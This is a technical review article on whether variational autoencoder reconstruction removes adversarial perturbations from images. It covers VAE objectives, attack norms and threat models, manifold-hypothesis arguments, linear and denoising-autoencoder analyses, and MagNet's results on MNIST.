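# Does variational autoencoder reconstruction remove adversarial perturbations?

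## Variational autoencoders, adversarial inputs and the claim in dispute

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from that list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to see, that an attacker computes to make a neural network give a wrong output. Since at least 2014, researchers have tried passing images through an autoencoder before classifying them, hoping that reconstruction removes such perturbations. Since 2017, they have supported the idea with a geometric argument about the set of natural images. Cleaning inputs with a generative model is called purification. Whether a VAE can do this depends on how it handles images unlike any in its training data, and researchers disagree about that.

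### How a VAE works

It helps to start with the plain autoencoder. Its encoder $f$ turns an image $x$, which is just a long list of pixel values, into a much shorter list $z = f(x)$, the code. Its decoder $g$ turns the code back into a full-size image $g(f(x))$, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks to make the average squared distance between images and their reconstructions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(f(x))\|_2^2,$$

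as small as possible over the training set. The code is too short to store every pixel separately, so the networks have to exploit whatever regularities the images share. The distance between an input and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error.

A plain autoencoder leaves open what the decoder does with codes that no training image produces. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, dealt with this by making both halves probabilistic. Their model treats every image as the product of two random steps. First comes a draw of a code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, usually a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean zero and variance one in each coordinate). Then comes a draw of an image from $p_\theta(x|z)$, a distribution that the decoder computes from the code. The encoder works in the other direction. For an image $x$ it outputs a cloud of plausible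 codes, $q_\phi(z|x)$, in the form of a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$ of the code. The letters $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the weights of the decoder and the encoder. Training then maximises, for each image,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part is the reconstruction term: draw a code from the cloud and see how probable the decoder makes the original image. With a Gaussian decoder of mean $g_\theta(z)$ and variance $\tau^2$ this comes to $-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\mathbb{E}\|x - g_\theta(z)\|^2$ plus a constant, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out. So it is squared error again, now averaged over the cloud. The second part is the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another.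 For Gaussians it has a simple form:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the cloud matches the prior. It rises as the means move away from zero, which keeps the codes of different images near the origin. It also grows without limit as any $\sigma_j$ shrinks towards zero, so the encoder cannot reduce its cloud to a point, which would make the VAE a plain autoencoder.

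The whole objective is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between the two equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the true posterior, the distribution of codes that, according to the decoder, could have produced the image.

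The decoder has to rebuild $x$ from any code in the cloud, so neighbouring codes decode to similar images, and a perturbation that shifts the code only slightly may do no harm. But training evaluates the objective only at training images. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that even a perfect optimum leaves the encoder uncontrolled on all other images, which include adversarially perturbed ones.

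### Adversarial perturbations and their size

Kingma and Welling listed image denoising among the possible uses of their model. In the same month, December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described a kind of noise that earlier work on denoising had not considered. They searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label. Using such changes, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

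Their experiments on handwritten digits show how little adversarial changes resemble ordinary noise. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues measured a perturbation's size by its L2 norm, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, which is its Euclidean length. The other common limit is on the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why even a tight L-infinity limit protects so little. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. By changing every pixel by $\epsilon$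 in the direction of its weight's sign, the attacker raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. This increase grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm stays at $\epsilon$. Random noise does not have this effect because its changes to the score cancel on average.

The same method works on deep networks if the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the classifier's error, the direction in which the error rises fastest. On a photograph, $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the network GoogLeNet's label. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, $\epsilon = 0.25$ gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger one 89.4%.

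The two norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.25 produces an L2 length of $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$, while shifting one pixel by 0.25 produces an L2 length of 0.25. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, therefore means little without the norm and size of the perturbation.

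### What the attacker knows

The kind of attack matters even more. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the classifier alone and ignores the autoencoder in front of it. In a surrogate attack, the attacker knows how the defence works but lacks its parameters, so they train copies of it and attack those. This can work because perturbations can transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that many perturbations computed on one network also fooled another that they had trained from scratch on different images. An adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline, including the autoencoder.

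An early experiment by Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shows how much the results can depend on whether the attack takes the defence into account. They trained a plain autoencoder to map adversarial digits back to the clean originals and placed it before a classifier. Against perturbations that ignored the autoencoder, the error rate of one small network fell from nearly 100% to 2.3%, about what it was on clean digits. They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. This attack succeeded with an average distortion of 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the bare classifier, so adding the autoencoder had made the classifier easier to attack.

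Papers on this subject use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. A black-box attacker is usually one who cannot see inside the classifier. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), the best-known autoencoder defence, instead uses the term for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but does not know the defence's parameters, and uses "graybox" for one who knows everything about the defence except those parameters. Its black-box tests use attacks that do not take the defence into account. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a "white-box" attack that also ignores the purification step, and treats adaptive attacks as a further case. Results labelled "black-box" in one paper and "white-box" in another can therefore come from much the same test.

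### The argument from the manifold hypothesis

The case for purification by autoencoder rests on the manifold hypothesis. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* as the idea that data in a space of $D$ dimensions (for images, one per pixel value) often lie on a surface of much lower dimension $d^*$, called the data manifold. Natural images are extremely rare among all possible images, since filling in pixels at random would practically never produce one. They are also smoothly connected to their neighbours, since slightly deforming a natural image gives another. Estimates of the dimension of common image datasets are consistently orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

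*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) still calls the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images, though it lists many experiments that support it. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that image datasets look more like several disconnected pieces of differing dimension than a single surface.

Granting the hypothesis, the argument runs:

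1. Natural images of a given kind lie on the data manifold, or very close to it.
2. An adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold.
3. A decoder that has learned from natural images can only output images on the manifold.
4. So encoding and decoding a perturbed image brings it back to a natural image close to where it started, without the perturbation.

Step 2 is plausible as a general rule, because a thin surface in a high-dimensional space has far more directions leading away from it than along it, but it has exceptions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that being off the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that they also exist on the manifold. An on-manifold perturbation produces a natural image, so there is no reason to expect a decoder that outputs natural images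 to undo it. Step 2 holds under Meng's definition of an adversarial example, which excludes anything that occurs naturally, but the argument then doesn't cover on-manifold attacks.

Step 3 conflates the data manifold with the learned manifold, which is the set of images a trained decoder can output. The two may differ. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a paper on recovering private training data with an image generator, distinguishes the "data manifold" from the "generator manifold" and offers only the hope that they are similar. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain how they can diverge even when an autoencoder reconstructs every natural image perfectly. The encoder may leave part of the code space unused, and the decoder, which was not trained on those codes, may turn them into images that are nothing like the data. The KL term of a VAE reduces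 this problem by spreading the codes over the prior, but Brown's finding suggests it cannot remove it. A decoder is a continuous function on a connected space of codes, so its outputs form a connected set. If natural images form separate pieces, a decoder that reaches all of them must also output unnatural images in between.

Step 4 is the weakest. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some points off the manifold, so a perturbed image at one of those points would pass through unchanged. The training objective also doesn't require the reconstruction of a perturbed image to be close to the original image. Cemgil and colleagues found that a normally trained VAE does not even encode its own outputs consistently. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted. A projection would have left the picture unchanged after the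 first pass, because a projection maps every point in its target set to itself.

### Three claims in one

The statement that a VAE removes adversarial perturbations bundles together several things that can come apart. Write $x$ for the clean image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction of $x + \delta$. The statement might mean that:

1. $\hat{x}$ lies on the data manifold;
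2. $\hat{x}$ is nearer to the clean image than the input was, $\|\hat{x} - x\| < \|\delta\|$, which is what makes a map a denoiser;
3. the classifier gives $\hat{x}$ the correct label.

A VAE might reconstruct a perturbed 4 as a flawless 9, which is on the manifold but has the wrong label. Or suppose the perturbation has an L2 length of 1, and the VAE blurs images slightly, so that even a clean image's reconstruction is at a distance of 3 from the original. If the perturbed image has exactly the same reconstruction, the VAE has removed the perturbation completely, yet the output is three times as far from the clean image as the input was. A classifier that tolerates blur will still label it correctly. Conversely, the VAE can remove nine tenths of the perturbation and still leave enough to fool the classifier.

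These claims also need different evidence. Robust accuracy tests only the label. Closeness to the clean image is easy to measure in an experiment, where the clean image is available. Nobody has an equation for the data manifold, so researchers use substitutes such as reconstruction error, which can mislead because an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some points that are off the manifold.

Some researchers hold that reconstructing an image with an autoencoder trained only on clean images is enough to remove adversarial perturbations. Meng expected the autoencoder to turn a slightly perturbed image into a nearby natural one, whatever the attack method.

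Other researchers accept the geometric argument but doubt that ordinary training is enough to make an autoencoder remove perturbations, so they train or run it explicitly as a denoiser. *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trains it on corrupted inputs. Cemgil and colleagues train the encoder to be consistent with the decoder, and Yang and colleagues adjust the input step by step until it scores well on the VAE's objective.

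More sceptical researchers regard the autoencoder as one more network to attack. Gu and Rigazio concluded from their experiments on digits that an attacker can trace the classifier's error back through any such preprocessing step and find new perturbations that it does not remove.

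## What encoding and decoding does to a perturbation

When a VAE's encoder and decoder are both linear, an exact formula describes what the VAE does to a perturbation, and the result is favorable for purification. This favorable result depends on the encoder matching the decoder everywhere, including on images unlike the training data. The encoder in a deep VAE is not guaranteed to do so.

### The linear VAE

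Suppose we subtract the average image from every image, so that the data centre on zero, and the decoder turns a code $z$ into the image $Wz$, where $W$ is a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per number in the code. The model then adds independent noise of variance $v$ to each pixel ($v$ is the $\tau^2$ of the VAE objective above). This model is called probabilistic principal component analysis, or probabilistic PCA.

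Given an image $x$, the most probable code is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{v}\|x - Wz\|^2 + \|z\|^2.$$

The first part measures how badly the code fits the image, and the second comes from the Gaussian prior. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(W^\top W + vI)\,z = W^\top x$. Because everything in the model is Gaussian, this code is also the mean of the true posterior, so an ideal encoder outputs it. Decoding it gives the reconstruction, which Cemgil and colleagues work out as an example in their appendix:

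$$g(f(x)) = Px, \qquad P = W(W^\top W + vI)^{-1}W^\top.$$

Since $P$ is a matrix, $P(x+\delta) = Px + P\delta$. What happens to the perturbation doesn't depend on the image at all.

To see what $P$ does, break $W$ into its singular directions. These are perpendicular directions in pixel space, one per number in the code, each with a strength $s$, its singular value. $P$ multiplies the part of a perturbation that lies along such a direction by

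$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+v}.$$

The encoder removes any part of the perturbation perpendicular to all the columns of $W$, because $W^\top$ maps that part to zero. As $v$ shrinks towards 0, every factor approaches 1, and $P$ approaches $W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$, the orthogonal projection that ordinary PCA uses.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose the code has 10 numbers and $v$ is near 0. A random perturbation of length 1 has its squared length spread evenly, on average, over all 784 dimensions. Only 10/784 of the squared length falls inside the subspace, so the perturbation comes out with a length of about $\sqrt{10/784} \approx 0.11$. A perturbation that lies inside the subspace shrinks much less. With $s^2 = 9$ and $v = 1$, the factor is $9/10$, so a perturbation of length 1 comes out with a length of 0.9.

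(These figures assume that the decoder receives the mean code. Decoding a random draw from the cloud of codes adds noise of variance $vs^2/(s^2+v)$ along each direction. With ten directions at $s^2=9$ and $v=1$, that noise has a typical length of 3, three times the length of the perturbation.)

Training determines $s$ and $v$. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the best linear VAE matches the best probabilistic PCA model. At that optimum, $s^2 = \lambda - v$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction and $v$ is the average variance in the directions that the model leaves out. The factor is therefore $1 - v/\lambda$, so a perturbation survives best along the directions in which natural images vary most. These directions are presumably also the most useful to a classifier.

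Raising $v$ by hand would shrink such a perturbation further, but would shrink the image by the same factor. Once $v$ exceeds $\lambda$, the model stops using the direction. Lucas and colleagues attribute posterior collapse, in which a VAE stops using part of its code, to this effect.

The formula also settles when the output is nearer to the clean image than the input was. With $v$ near 0, the reconstruction of $x+\delta$ differs from $x$ by two perpendicular pieces: $P\delta$, the part of the perturbation that survives, and $(I-P)x$, the detail of the clean image that the subspace cannot hold. The perturbation itself consists of $P\delta$ and $(I-P)\delta$. By Pythagoras, the output is nearer exactly when

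$$\|(I-P)x\| < \|(I-P)\delta\|.$$

The left side is the reconstruction error of the clean image. So even a perfect orthogonal projection is a denoiser only if the part of the perturbation outside the subspace is larger than this error.

How much the projection helps a classifier depends on the attack. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights $w$ that point in a random direction. An attacker who ignores the autoencoder perturbs along $w$. A perturbation of length 1 would change the score by $\|w\|$ without the projection, but changes it by only about 1.3% of $\|w\|$ with it. An attacker who takes the projection into account perturbs along $Pw$ and changes the score by 11% of $\|w\|$, almost nine times as much. The linear VAE therefore gives some protection even against an adaptive attack, unless the classifier's weights already lie mostly inside the subspace.

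### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The linear VAE removes off-subspace perturbations because its encoder is the exact posterior of its decoder. Low reconstruction error on clean images doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will remove them, as an example with two pixels shows.

Let an image be a point $(x, y)$, and let all natural images lie on the horizontal axis, where $y=0$. The encoder computes $x + ay$ for some fixed number $a$, and the decoder turns a code $z$ into $(z, 0)$. The round trip is

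$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; (x + ay,\; 0).$$

A clean image $(x, 0)$ has zero reconstruction error for every value of $a$. Adding an off-manifold perturbation $(0, d)$ changes the output to $(x + ad, 0)$, so the perturbation has become $(ad, 0)$. It vanishes if $a = 0$ and is five times as long if $a = 5$. It also now lies along the manifold, so the output is a natural image and no test of naturalness would detect a problem. The first three steps of the manifold argument hold in this example, but the conclusion fails.

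Each of these round trips is a projection, since a second pass changes nothing. The projection is orthogonal when $a=0$ and oblique otherwise. Otto, Macchio and Rowley (2023) describe this difference in *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders* using fibres, the sets of inputs that share an output. Here the fibres are the lines $x + ay = \text{constant}$, which are vertical when $a=0$ and close to horizontal when $a=5$.

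Otto and colleagues point out that ordinary autoencoders are generally not projections. They build one that is by forcing the encoder to undo the decoder exactly. *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) uses the same construction. If $f(g(z)) = z$ for every code $z$, encoding and decoding twice gives the same result as doing it once, so the round trip is a projection. This condition does not determine the projection's direction, because the two-pixel autoencoder satisfies it for every $a$.

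Otto and colleagues want oblique projections because they simulate systems, such as fluid flows, in which a disturbed state quickly returns to a surface and then moves slowly along it. In one of their examples, the orthogonal projection puts the system at the wrong point on its path, and the error fades slowly. Projecting along the direction of the fast return avoids this error. The best projection therefore depends on how points left the surface. For perturbations with no preferred direction, the orthogonal projection is best.

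Ordinary training pushes $a$ somewhat towards 0, because real images don't lie exactly on a thin surface. If they scatter above and below the axis with variance $\eta^2$, independently of $x$, the average squared reconstruction error becomes $(1+a^2)\eta^2$, which is smallest at $a=0$. Otto and colleagues say that the usual training loss favours orthogonal projection, and *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) proves that an optimal linear autoencoder projects orthogonally onto the PCA subspace. But the proof only determines where the data points go, so it determines the map in every direction only if the data vary in every direction. Where they vary very little, training pushes $a$ towards 0 only very weakly.

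MNIST has directions with no variation, such as the corner pixels, which are black in every training image. In a fully connected encoder, the weights attached to a pixel that is always zero receive no gradient, so they keep their random initial values. An attacker who brightens those pixels sends the perturbation through random weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, would shrink them, and would also push $a$ to zero in the two-pixel example. Whether it shrinks them enough in a deep network depends on its strength and the length of training.

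The noise in VAE training doesn't prevent this problem, because it is added to the code, not to the image. Drawing the code from a distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_z$ centered on $x + ay$ adds $\sigma_z^2$ to the squared error of a clean image, whatever $a$ is. This smooths the decoder but doesn't constrain $a$. The KL term doesn't constrain $a$ either. The true posterior for this decoder has $a=0$, but training compares the encoder with it only at training images, where $y=0$.

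Noise on the input does constrain $a$. Train the autoencoder on inputs $(x + n_1, n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and ask it to return the clean image $(x, 0)$. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(n_1 + a n_2)^2 = \sigma^2(1 + a^2),$$

so training drives $a$ to 0. The remaining $\sigma^2$ comes from noise along the manifold, which turns one natural image into another.

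If the encoder may also rescale the first pixel, computing $bx + ay$, and the clean images have variance $\lambda$ along the axis, the error becomes $(b-1)^2\lambda + b^2\sigma^2 + a^2\sigma^2$. The best choice is then $a = 0$ and

$$b = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}.$$

This is the linear VAE's factor $s^2/(s^2+v)$, with the training noise in place of $v$. Training a linear autoencoder on noisy inputs therefore gives it the encoder that the VAE's model implies. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows more generally that, when the noise is small, the best linear denoiser is approximately the orthogonal projection onto the leading principal components.

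### Deep networks and the Jacobian

A deep autoencoder isn't linear, but a smooth one behaves almost linearly towards a small enough perturbation. Write $r(x) = g(f(x))$ for the round trip. Then

$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + J\delta, \qquad J = J_g J_f.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, and $J_f$ and $J_g$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. $J$ has the same role as $P$, but it varies between images.

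The reconstruction depends on the input only through the code, so the rank of $J$ cannot exceed the code's length. With 784 pixels and a code of 10 numbers, perturbations in at least 774 independent directions disappear to first order, whatever the networks have learned. This is the core of the argument for purification, and it holds without any assumption about manifolds.

But rank only counts the surviving directions. It doesn't limit how much $J$ stretches them, nor does it ensure that the vanishing directions are the ones that lead off the manifold. In the two-pixel example,

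$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is 1 for every $a$, but it can stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to $\sqrt{1+a^2}$, which is 5.1 when $a=5$. For that $a$, it completely removes only perturbations along $(-5, 1)$, which is nearly parallel to the manifold.

A test with random noise can easily miss such stretching. Suppose the autoencoder multiplies perturbations along ten directions of a 784-pixel image by 5 and removes the rest. A random perturbation of length 1 then typically comes out with length $5\sqrt{10/784} \approx 0.56$, so the autoencoder looks like a reasonable denoiser, even though it stretches a perturbation of length 1 along any of the ten directions to length 5.

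*Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) shows that the small perturbation of given L2 length that moves the code farthest follows the leading eigenvector of the encoder's pullback metric. For a deterministic encoder $f$ with Jacobian $J_f$, that metric is $J_f^\top J_f$, which gives the squared distance the code moves for any small step in pixel space. An attacker who has the encoder can compute the metric and find this direction.

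A small encoder Jacobian $J_f$ guarantees little on its own, because halving every code and having the decoder double it again halves $J_f$ but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In a VAE, the width of the encoder's distribution over codes is a natural unit for measuring a shift in the code, since a shift much smaller than that width hardly changes the distribution the decoder receives. Consistent with this, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) finds that a small encoder Jacobian and a large encoder variance both contribute to a VAE's robustness.

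### Training with noise

The two-pixel calculation is a small example of a denoising autoencoder. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, introduced the name for an autoencoder that receives a corrupted image and has to return the clean one. They corrupted images by setting a fixed share of pixels, chosen at random, to zero. They wanted good starting weights for deep classifiers and said explicitly that they weren't trying to build a competitive image denoiser. They also noted that researchers had used autoencoders for denoising as early as 1987.

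Research on denoising autoencoders had already described the geometric picture that purification later relied on, in which the network learns to move corrupted images back to the manifold, with bigger steps for images farther away. Copying the corrupted input doesn't solve this task, so the code doesn't have to be shorter than the image. Denoising training can therefore work without the rank limit, by shrinking the unwanted directions instead of removing them.

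Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, made this precise for Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel. They showed that the training objective is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|r(x) - x\|^2 + \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2\Big],$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian. For the two-pixel autoencoder the second part is $\sigma^2(1+a^2)$, the same as the direct calculation gave. The two parts pull against each other. To reconstruct neighbouring natural images correctly, the network has to keep them distinct, so $J$ must preserve steps along the manifold. In all other directions nothing opposes the penalty, and it shrinks $J$ towards zero.

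*Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) had proposed the same kind of penalty on the encoder's Jacobian alone. A decoder can undo the encoder's shrinking, so the effect of that penalty depends on how the two networks are tied. Alain and Bengio's penalty avoids this problem because it applies to encoding and decoding together.

### The correction as a gradient of log density

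Alain and Bengio's main result describes the correction $r(y) - y$ that an ideal denoising autoencoder makes to an input $y$. It is easiest to derive from an older identity, Tweedie's formula, which *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) uses as the starting point of a purification method.

Let $p$ be the probability density of clean images, and let $y$ be a clean image plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel. Under squared error, the best possible output is the average of all clean images that could have led to $y$, weighted by their probability given $y$. Call it $\mathbb{E}[x|y]$. The density of noisy images is

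$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx,$$

a blurred version of $p$. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $y$ produces a factor $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, and so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = p_\sigma(y)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[x|y] - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x|y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y).$$

The ideal denoiser moves the input in the direction in which the log density of noisy images rises fastest, by the noise variance times the gradient. This is exact for Gaussian noise of any size. As the noise shrinks, the blurred density approaches the real one, and Alain and Bengio's result follows:

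$$r(y) = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(y) + o(\sigma^2),$$

where the last term becomes negligible compared with $\sigma^2$.

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) lists Gaussian noise that tends to zero, squared error and continuous inputs as conditions for the result, so it doesn't cover the deleted pixels that Vincent and colleagues used. The result also describes the best function of any kind, so applying it to a network assumes enough capacity, enough training images and successful optimisation. The density must also be positive at $y$, which rules out the case that the manifold argument describes. If natural images lie exactly on a thin surface, their density is zero off that surface, so the gradient of the log density doesn't exist there.

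Suppose the surface has a little thickness, so that natural images scatter around the horizontal axis with variance $\eta^2$. By Tweedie's formula, the ideal denoiser multiplies an off-axis displacement by $\eta^2/(\eta^2 + \sigma^2)$, whereas the small-noise formula gives $1 - \sigma^2/\eta^2$. When the training noise $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\eta$, the two agree, and the autoencoder leaves 99% of the displacement in place. When $\sigma$ is three times $\eta$, the ideal denoiser leaves 10%, but the small-noise formula gives a useless factor of $-8$. At least in this example, the approximation is accurate only when the autoencoder removes almost nothing. To remove a perturbation, the training noise has to be large compared with the natural scatter, and the denoiser then smooths away most of that scatter too.

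Alain and Bengio found problems at both ends of this trade-off. Too much training noise gave a blurred version of the density, while too little left the autoencoder without examples far from the data, where it could behave strangely. They trained denoising autoencoders on points along a spiral in the plane and plotted the corrections as arrows. Near the spiral, the arrows correctly pointed back towards it. Farther out, the results varied between training runs. They show the two runs that looked best, and a failed run in which the arrows were wrong away from the spiral.

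Even in the good runs, the arrows from points to their reconstructions shrank to nothing halfway between two arms of the spiral, where the pulls toward the two arms cancel. Reconstruction error there is close to zero although no data lie nearby, so a low error can occur between two high-density regions as well as inside one.

### How far the projection picture holds

On a curved manifold, these cancellations begin at a distance called the reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. A flat plane has infinite reach, and a sphere of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the surface. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) argues that an ideal denoiser approximates the orthogonal projection when the noise is small compared with the reach.

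*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) bounds the approximation for the denoisers inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. At a fixed step, with noise $\sigma$ well below the reach, moving the input a small distance off the manifold changes the output by at most a constant times that distance times $\sigma^2/\text{reach}^2$. Moving the input along the manifold still changes the output. An ideal denoiser is therefore close to the $a=0$ autoencoder, with a curved surface in place of the straight axis.

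In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, Yan, Lai and Liao (2026) study autoencoders trained on a finite number of images, rather than ideal denoisers. They bound the expected squared distance between the output and the clean image when the noise is Gaussian, with a typical length $\ell$ below the reach. One part of the bound comes from the limited training data and falls roughly as $n^{-2/(d^*+2)}$ for $n$ images on a manifold of dimension $d^*$. With $d^*=10$, halving this part takes about 64 times as many images. Another part accounts for the chance that the noise moves an image beyond the reach, and it is tiny when the image has many pixels.

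The third part is of order $\ell^2 d^*/D$, where $D$ is the number of pixels. It comes from noise along the manifold, which projection cannot remove. With a ten-dimensional manifold and 784 pixels, its square root is $0.11\,\ell$ times a constant, so the curved case scales in the same way as the linear one. The constant is at least 2 in Yan and colleagues' bound, though that bound may well be loose.

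Where manifolds for different kinds of image cross or come close, the bound has an additional term, because noise can carry an image from one to the other. Yan and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on all 60,000 MNIST training images with heavy noise (standard deviation 0.71 per pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1). They made two noisy copies of the same clean image of a 1, drawing the noise independently for each. The autoencoder reconstructed one copy as a 1 and the other as a 7.

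All these guarantees average over random noise, which has only about $d^*/D$ of its squared length along the manifold, whereas an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies entirely along it. After an ideal projection, such a perturbation of length $\ell$ leaves a squared error of about $\ell^2$. For a ten-dimensional manifold in 784 pixels, this is roughly 78 times the squared error left by random noise of the same length.

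## The case that reconstruction is enough

An attacker who has studied only the classifier doesn't design the perturbation to survive reconstruction, so the autoencoder may remove nearly all of its effect, as projection did in the linear example. Supporters of plain reconstruction mainly have this kind of attacker in mind.

They also have practical reasons for wanting it to work. The obvious alternative is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the classifier's training set and so requires the defender to guess the attack. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained digit classifiers on one kind of attack, and the classifiers got only 1% to 28% of the digits right under a stronger one. An autoencoder learns from clean images alone, so the defender doesn't have to guess. It also leaves the classifier unchanged, so one autoencoder can protect any classifier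 for the same kind of image. Reconstruction is also fast because it takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder, whereas Defense-GAN searches for a suitable code with hundreds of gradient steps per image.

### How MagNet works

Meng designed MagNet to handle two causes of misclassification. An input may lie far from the data manifold, such as a picture with no digit in it given to a classifier that must answer with a digit. Or it may lie just off the manifold, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet has detectors that reject inputs of the first kind. For the second kind, it has a reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the input. The reformer can move nearby inputs towards the manifold, but not distant ones.

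The simpler detector uses an autoencoder and rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng used two of these detectors, one measuring the error in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel differences) and one in the L2 norm. Meng set each threshold so that the detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images.

A second type of detector is meant for adversarial images with a small reconstruction error. It runs the classifier on both the input and its reconstruction and compares the resulting class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

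$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

A classifier should give a natural image nearly the same probabilities before and after reconstruction. Meng observed that the probabilities for an adversarial image can change a lot even when reconstruction barely changes the pixels. Both sets of probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that differences are hard to see, so Meng first divided the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40 to spread the probabilities out.

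MagNet uses ordinary autoencoders that compress very little and have no prior, KL term or random codes. On MNIST, the reformer's narrowest layer holds $14 \times 14 \times 3 = 588$ numbers for 784 pixels, so the rank limit guarantees the removal of only 196 directions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the hidden layers are as large as the image, so the rank limit doesn't guarantee the removal of any. For CIFAR-10, Meng also added a little Gaussian noise to the inputs during training. This makes the reformer a denoising autoencoder, so the MNIST results are the better test of plain reconstruction.

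### What MagNet achieved

Meng tested MagNet on MNIST against ten attacks made without knowledge of the defence. MagNet handled over 99% of the attacked images correctly for nine of the attacks and 92.0% for the tenth. Accuracy on clean digits fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.1%.

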